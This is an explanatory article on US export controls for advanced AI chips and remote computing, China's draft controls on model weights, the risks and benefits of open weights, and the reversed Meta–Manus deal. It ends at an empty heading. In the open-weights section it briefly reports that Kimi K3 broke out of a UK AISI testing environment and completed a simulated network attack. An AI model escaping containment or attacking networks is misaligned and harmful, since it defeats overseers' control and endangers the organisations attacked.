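Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a licence for an advanced chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology. The chip remains subject to US controls after another foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

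Controls on shipments do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay outside China, for example in Malaysia. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### From the first controls to the H200 policy

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training large models, has needed a licence for export to China since then. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slower chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits, and the controls now cover both chips. BIS said the purpose was to keep China from buying or making advanced chips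 "critical for military advantage".

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, days before leaving office. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers, listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The first tier included the United States and 18 close partners. Most countries were in the second and would have had national quotas, each equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years. The third included Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

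Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

In January 2026, the administration loosened the limits on direct sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. The applicant must show that production for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Officials still normally refuse applications to sell more powerful chips.

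### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while BIS takes public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this unusual wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

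The main part applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to such a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, companies from restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance (TPP) is the official measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips involved. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

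Under the rule, a customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, but a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese founder does not. The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several connected buildings. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Suppose the following customers all rent H100s from data centres in Germany.

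| Customer | H100 chips | Does the data-centre rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank | 2,000 | No |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 2,000 | Yes |
| A German company training a model for a Chinese one | 2,000 | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer that only ranks products for shoppers | 2,000 | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement |
| A Chinese developer using one separate site | 500 | No |
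| The same developer using two linked sites | 500 at each | Yes |

The retailer qualifies for an exception for systems that only recommend commercial products or content. A system that also writes text or makes images does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm the exception before using it, because the rule's introduction seems to require operators of such systems to get a licence after 90 days.

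Even the developer's use of 500 chips may require a licence. BIS maintains that an older rule already requires one if a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. That rule would apply if the site had 900 chips in all, because 500 is more than half.

### Checks on the customers of a data centre

Chip suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

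Checks on customers who rent chips should work better than Anthropic's checks on people who use Claude. Someone who rents a thousand advanced chips signs a large contract, and the data centre can count the chips in use. Someone distilling Claude can spread requests across 25,000 ordinary-looking accounts, but a large training run is hard to split up this way.

The data centre may still not know who a customer is training a model for. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to companies from restricted countries and let the data centre audit the customer and end the service. A middleman could pass the first check by lying about its client, so auditing customers matters more than getting them to sign the contract.

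If an operator starts providing too much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs permission, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that took no part in the original export.

### The five countries and existing contracts

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to about 45 countries now need such licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

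Recipients with an American parent company are exempt in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still has to follow the data-centre rule if it serves Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 in guidance of 1 December, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that applying before then is not enough. Operators that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", but BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no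 answer.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain because BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on remote use, which has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill.

BIS can reply that the new rule controls the hardware, not the service. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips, and weaker when a foreign operator bought its chips years ago and has changed only its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. A court could reject the rule for chips already abroad and leave the licence requirement for new shipments in place.

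### What 12 million units of computing power can do

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which press reports round to 750.

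For 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold allows 12 million / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so at a utilisation of 40 per cent they would together do 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Dividing a task's total computation by this rate gives the time the task would take.

| Task | Computation | Time in 16-bit arithmetic | Time in 8-bit arithmetic |
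|---|---|---|---|
| One training pass on 29 billion tokens of another model's answers | 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| First training of a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time, on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| A larger training run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| A frontier model as the three American state laws define it | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

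The last column assumes that the chips work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit and that utilisation stays at 40 per cent. Some developers already do part of their training in 8-bit, so the 16-bit times are more likely to be too long than too short.

A company would not spend ten years training a model. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, it would need about 32,000 H100s, 43 times the threshold. The run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 6,400. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent large training runs at a single site unless BIS grants a licence. It is also less than half the maximum small order that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence.

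Smaller tasks remain possible. Five hours is enough for the distillation pass in the table, so the rule does little to stop a company from training an existing model on copied answers. The same 750 chips could also serve a finished model to the public. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time needs about 6 × 10^10 operations per token. At 10 per cent utilisation, the chips would produce about 108 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

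A Chinese developer could rent that much at each of ten unconnected sites. It could not easily use the sites together for one large training run, because connecting them would make them linked data centres. But it could use them to answer customers, run experiments or generate training data, which would free its chips in China for larger runs.

AnJie Broad finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from restricted countries together. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, each has about 1.6 million units, well under the limit, but together they have almost 16 million. Counting customers together would make the rule much stricter, because a data centre would have to refuse even small customers once the combined total reached the limit.

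### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

The clearest sign that the controls have had an effect is the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates a 16-fold American advantage, which would give the leading American companies about 94 per cent of the combined computing power of the two countries' leading companies. The controls don't explain the whole gap, since American companies also spend more and could outbid Chinese buyers in an open market.

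The controls also do not keep out every chip, and officials find it far harder to prove where chips went after crossing a border than to count them there. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

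Estimates of how many chips reach China are rough because smugglers hide their sales. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 230,000 chips. But these sales were not necessarily illegal.

The new rule may already be affecting Chinese companies' plans. Zhipu had intended to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the limits on computing power could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would appear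 in January 2027 at the company's usual pace, but a person familiar with the company now expects it around the middle of that year.

These reports rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot AI's estimate is a worst case. The company can still rent computing power below the threshold, and its suppliers can apply for licences. It has also been looking for it in Europe, though the same limit applies there.

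The rule cannot have caused most of the delay to GLM-5.5 so far, because it took effect only on 19 November and existing data centres have until February to get a licence. One of the sources instead blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. A model with about 3 trillion parameters is also difficult to train, and large projects often run late.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects limits on rented chips to slow new flagship models, because developers do the expensive first training run with their own data and a great deal of computation. Distillation, or training on other models' answers, happens mostly in later training, so better defences against it should first slow the smaller releases between flagships.

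Suppliers have reacted faster than the deadlines require. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asia now has spare computing capacity. These reports are better early evidence of the rule's effect than a delayed model release, because they concern access to computing power, which the rule restricts.

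The gap in capability is harder to use as evidence. In mid-2026, after more than three years of chip controls, leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the frontier. The controls did not keep Chinese developers far behind. But for much of that time those developers were renting restricted chips abroad and copying American models, so nobody has yet seen what the controls would achieve without these workarounds.

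### Huawei's chips and more efficient models

Critics argue that the controls speed up the development of China's chip industry. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and Chan expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips to have an advantage now. China could eventually become less vulnerable to American restrictions of any kind.

Huawei's chips are still much slower than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35,000 to 50,000 trillion, depending on the task. A Chinese company would need about 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, before allowing for the extra power and the difficulty of connecting so many. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast.

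Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Moonshot AI and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their competitors do, so the new rule should affect them more.

Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use fewer chips. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect. The model has 750 billion parameters, but Zhipu claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Work on the design must have begun before the rule took effect.

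Defenders of the controls can answer that American companies have far more chips and can adopt the same methods once their inventors publish them. This reply is persuasive if the aim is to keep a lead, but much less so if the aim is to stop China from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

### Control or diffusion as an export strategy

The argument over chips is also about what the United States wants from its exports. One strategy is to deny rivals the best technology for as long as possible. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, defended the November rule on these grounds. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

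The other strategy is to spread American technology as widely as possible. In this debate, "diffusion" means a policy of selling chips and services abroad, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited such sales. Supporters of the strategy argue that foreign companies will write their software for American chips, American companies will earn money for research, and Washington will keep influence over countries that depend on its suppliers. A customer that Washington refuses may buy from Huawei instead and help pay for Huawei's next chip.

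The lost business extends beyond China. If Nvidia has stopped sending servers to Southeast Asia, hospitals and universities there may have to wait for computing power that no Chinese company was going to use. The November rule also tightens the conditions for factories to make advanced chips for foreign designers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers from Israel, a close ally, cannot get the easier of two kinds of approval, and those that don't already have the other kind face immediate disruption.

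The case for diffusion depends mainly on whether Huawei can supply the customers that Nvidia loses. As long as China cannot make enough chips for its own developers, it has few to export to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, and strict controls delay US sales more than they drive customers away. Once Huawei can export in large numbers, the same controls will give it its first foreign buyers. Advocates of control would add that US influence abroad matters little if China has caught up in the meantime.

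US policy uses both strategies. When BIS announced its November rule, it committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". Most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but officials normally grant it, and shipments to approved recipients there don't need one. Officials may let a Chinese company buy H200s for use in China, while a Malaysian data centre needs permission to rent more than a few hundred of them to the same company.

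Controlling chip sales more strictly than rentals would make more sense. Once a chip is in China, American officials have little power over who uses it or for what. A rented chip stays in a building that an allied government can inspect, and the operator can cut off the customer. BIS could use its case-by-case licences to require reports on large training runs and a right to end the service, but it has not yet said how it will decide those cases.

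## China's draft export controls and the release of open weights

American chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train strong models, but they have no effect on models already published. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on the largest and most capable models. The draft would require a company to get a licence before sending such a model's weights abroad, but officials would grant the licence automatically for open releases.

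### Why an open release is irreversible

When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch the model off within hours because customers had never received the weights. A developer that has published its weights can delete them from its own website, but people who have already downloaded them still have working copies and can share them.

The developer also can no longer see what users do, which matters most for attacks that take several attempts. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent in ten attempts and 88 per cent in 20. These figures are only illustrative, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. A provider of hosted access may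 notice the first few attempts and ban the user, but nobody can ban a user who runs the model privately. A well-defended company might also notice repeated attempts.

Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the filters around a hosted model do not come with the weights. A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it. Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at UK AISI, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November. Moonshot AI can fix such a fault in its hosted service, but copies of the original weights will still have it.

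Developers cannot recall a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, so they have good reason to test a model thoroughly before release. If they withhold a model that turns out to be harmless, they can still publish it later. But delay disadvantages legitimate users, so the risk of an irreversible release doesn't justify withholding every model forever.

### What Announcement 48 would control

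China's commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports that dates from 2001. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would face a ban and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The bans and licences are only proposals, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it. The rule on foreign control would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, which was reversed. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on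 the list. ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

For large models, the licence would cover weights, source code, architecture, important saved versions from training, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to share a training method with a foreign partner even if the model itself never left China.

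A model needs a licence if it meets any of three tests: its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its capability is "world-leading". A model is world-leading if it ranks in the global top ten on a recognised evaluation of overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

Other rules depend on the training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law. Companies would need a licence to export models trained on "important data", which could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked. A model would be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met further safety conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key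 tech* (2026) describes important data as part of the size test, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both list it separately.

### A model with 2.4 trillion parameters

Suppose a developer wants to export a model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through a small part of the network. Assume the developer trained its model on 35 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion).

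That is a fifth of the computation threshold. The developer would have had to train the model on 175 trillion tokens to reach it. But the model exceeds the parameter threshold by 20 per cent, so it would need a licence. The table compares it with three other designs, all trained on 35 trillion tokens.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training computation | At least 10^26 FLOP? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
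|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
| 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
| 1.9 trillion | 120 billion | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |

For now, the size test matters more than the computation test. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computation threshold. Four Chinese models released by then had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

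A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model. The 1.9-trillion-parameter model in the table takes more computation than the first model but meets neither numerical test. It might still need a licence because of its ranking, which is much harder to predict. Rankings often disagree, and the draft does not name the ones that count. One good result might be enough, and a weak but popular model might qualify on usage alone.

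The ranking test also becomes harder to meet as better models appear, because it applies at the time of export. A model below both numerical thresholds could need a licence in January but not in June, if ten better models had appeared by then. The numerical thresholds, by contrast, stay fixed as models grow. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the size test may soon cover most Chinese flagship models.

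### What the draft leaves free

A model that meets one of the tests would not always need an ordinary licence. The commerce ministry explained how the treatment differs in answers to reporters, which 凤凰网 published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or their own software, while the weights stay in China | No licence |
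| As a reduced version on the user's own device | No licence |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |
| As weights that the developer publishes for the first time | Automatic licence |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Automatic licence may be available |
| As weights handed to a foreign cloud company | Ordinary licence |

Hosted access stays outside the Chinese controls, whereas the US Commerce Department treated it as an export in June.

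The exemption for public weights makes sense because nobody can recall them. A control could work only at their first release, and the ministry intends to let exports proceed at that point once they are registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If officials approve every open release this way, the rule will hardly slow the spread of open weights. It will mainly restrict private deals, such as licensing closed weights to a foreign cloud company, which protects Chinese companies' intellectual property better than it keeps dangerous models from criminals.

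Officials could later apply the rules less generously. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it is unclear how the quick approval will work in practice and warns that the new compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

The draft is stricter on tools for cyber attacks. It would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The automatic licence covers only restricted technologies, so it would not help a developer whose model fell under the ban. It is uncertain how officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code.

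Registration seems to have been quick so far. A Chinese state broadcaster, quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. State media have an interest in showing that the system works, and two early cases may not be typical.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the Global Times opinion article *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as routine but did not report an outcome. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Until the ministries publish a final catalogue, companies have to register exports under rules that may change.

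### How Chinese developers responded

The day after the consultation closed, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Earlier Qwen flagships had open weights, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough to meet the size test. *Qwen4-Max Released* (TecAdmin, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model ranked sixth on Code Arena, a coding leaderboard, so it might meet the ranking test too. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight versions but gave no date.

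The draft does not fully explain this decision, because an open release would qualify for an automatic licence. Alibaba may doubt that approval will be automatic, or it may have commercial reasons, since other firms can sell access to a company's best model once it is published. Concern about misuse may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's security after a series of cyber incidents.

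Other developers have reduced their models' ability to help with attacks. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Such warnings help the organisations that receive them, but they do not reduce the model's ability to build exploits.

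Only the timing links the draft to the changes at Tencent and Moonshot AI, and Z.ai acted two months before the draft appeared. The companies may also have been responding to public concern or to other government pressure. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

Leaving material about attacks out of training should work better than teaching a model to refuse, because users would have to add a missing ability instead of just removing a refusal. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this cost-effective but "not perfect". Cyber skills improve along with general programming skills, so a developer may not be able to remove them without making the model worse at ordinary work. Removing them would also make the model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find flaws.

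### Marginal risk

In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported. This is evidence of real misuse, which a laboratory test can't provide. But the number of countries doesn't show how much the model helped or whether the attacks would have failed without it. It also doesn't show whether the hackers ran the published weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service, which a limit on open weights would not affect.

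*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a test for such cases based on marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and other technology. An analyst first specifies the threat, then estimates how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, judges how easily defenders could respond, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

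Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown how much risk open models added. In their own examples, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent.

The judgement on software flaws needs reconsidering in 2026. Without open models, a criminal group that wants to break into small, poorly defended companies could hire a skilled attacker, who would need about 20 hours for an attack like the one in UK AISI's simulation. It could also try to misuse a hosted model. The best hosted models are better at such attacks than Kimi K3, but their providers filter requests and ban users. With an open model, the group could automate the work cheaply, though unreliably, without a provider monitoring its use.

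Defenders can respond by patching software, and large companies often do so quickly. Smaller companies and volunteer projects are slower. By late May, volunteer projects had patched only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The marginal risk to poorly defended targets is therefore probably higher than it was in 2024. The evidence for increased risk is weaker for well-defended targets, because UK AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and the CrowdStrike figure does not show how well the victims were protected.

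The result also depends on the baseline an analyst chooses for a new model. If ten successive releases each raise an attack's success rate by 5 percentage points, each adds little to the last, but together they raise the rate from zero to 50 per cent. A developer could defend each release by comparing it with the one before. Shevlane and Dafoe criticised a similar excuse for publishing research, that someone else will soon publish it anyway. A regulator could deal with this by comparing each new model with both the latest open model and what was available on a fixed earlier date.

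### The benefits of openness

The first argument for open weights is competition. Once a developer publishes a model, many companies can offer access to it, and none can charge much more than the cost of running it. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers switch between models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were based on them. Restricting such models would affect many products in which no Chinese company is named.

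Researchers can examine open weights directly, change them and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. The provider of a hosted model can alter or withdraw it halfway through a study. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone else.

Defenders benefit as well, because a security team with a suitable open model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for a provider's approval. Nvidia and dozens of other organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to promote tools that security teams can inspect and adapt. Shivam points out that Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because wider use of open models increases demand for its chips.

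Foreign users also want independence. At the G7 summit in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" on AI that other economies depend on. No government can do that to a model already on a company's own servers. But the company still depends on the developer for the next version, and a Chinese licensing system could delay that version or prevent its release abroad. Because of Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max, people already cannot download the weights of its newest flagship model.

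### American options

The United States could use export controls, purchasing rules, licences or duties on the companies that host models. US export law has so far not restricted published weights. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it excluded open-weight models. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained a model covered by the rule on chips subject to US controls would have needed an American licence even to give it to another company in China.

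Even if the government claimed the same authority over open weights in a new rule, it would have no practical way to stop a Chinese developer from uploading them. Controls on chips and rented computing power are more realistic, but they affect only future models.

A ban on government purchases is much easier to enforce. Texas, for example, barred DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025. A purchasing ban can protect official data from a foreign hosted service and reduce dependence on a foreign supplier. It adds less protection if an agency would otherwise run downloaded weights on its own isolated machines, although the model could still contain hidden faults. The ban doesn't affect criminals, who can get the model themselves.

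Congress could require American developers to get a licence before publishing dangerous weights. Such a law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which makes it especially hard for the government to justify restricting speech before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

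Courts have not settled how these cases apply to model weights. Weights look less like speech than source code does, since people cannot read them and mainly use them to run a model. This difference would help the government, but the government would probably still have to show that the restriction served an important purpose without limiting much more speech than necessary. A licensing requirement for models that had failed a specific safety test would be easier to defend than one for every large model. The government's case would be weaker if people could already download an equally capable foreign model.

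The remaining option is to regulate the companies that distribute models or run them for others. Regulators could require sites that share weights to remove versions advertised for crime, or to check who downloads the few models that officials consider most dangerous. They could also require cloud companies that run open models for customers to watch for misuse, as the original developer does with a hosted model.

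These duties would be more effective for very large models because few people can run them at home. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up about 2.4 trillion bytes at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 30 chips, or 15 if the user compressed them to 4 bits. Many users would have to rent that hardware, which gives cloud companies a chance to notice an attack. But criminals can use stolen servers or foreign hosts, and smaller models, which need far less hardware, are improving. Monitoring would also take away some of the privacy that leads people to choose open models.

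### Why a ban in one country is not enough

A national ban delays the spread of a capability only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally good model. Suppose a Chinese company plans to release a model in January, and an American company will publish one with the same abilities in June. A Chinese ban would delay the rest of the world's access to those abilities by five months. If the American release were due in February, the delay would be one month. Models published before the ban would stay available.

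An American ban on open releases would currently achieve less than a Chinese one, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The American ban would make users in the United States and abroad more dependent on Chinese developers, while attackers could keep downloading the same models.

A limit agreed by both countries could last longer, although a developer in a third country might eventually catch up. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other governments on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. But its draft contains little that other governments could match, because the automatic licence for open releases does not depend on the result of any safety test.

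## The reversed sale of Manus and controls on people and capital

A company that keeps its weights and code private can still pass on its expertise by selling itself to a foreign buyer. China reversed one such sale in April 2026, when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. The United States restricts the flow of money and expertise to China through rules on Americans who invest in Chinese AI companies or help Chinese chipmakers.

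### The sale and its reversal

Manus makes an AI agent that plans a task, uses other software and delivers a finished result. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, developed the early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A related Singapore company later became its public owner.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Manus launches its agent |
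| April–May 2025 | Benchmark, an American venture fund, leads a $75 million investment and one of its partners joins the board |
| Mid-2025 | Manus moves its headquarters and core team to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will assess the deal |
| March 2026 | Officials question two founders, who then reportedly cannot leave China |
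| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to reverse it |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumes independent operations |
| 8 October 2026 | Manus announces more than $500 million in new investment |

Press estimates of the sale price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the parties never disclosed it. Meta had said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). These changes may have reassured US officials, but they would also have completed the company's departure from China.

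Meta's purchase of Manus had apparently closed before China blocked it. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that in June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus's product. Tencent, HongShan and other investors then raised the money to buy Manus back, according to a source quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Even if Meta returned the shares and deleted files, its engineers would still know what they had learned from Manus staff.

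The order probably kept little technical capability from Meta. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society, told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus has no large model of its own and is valuable because it makes other companies' models more useful and cheaper to run. But the reversal kept a successful business and its staff under mainly Chinese ownership. Manus still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing.

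### The legal grounds

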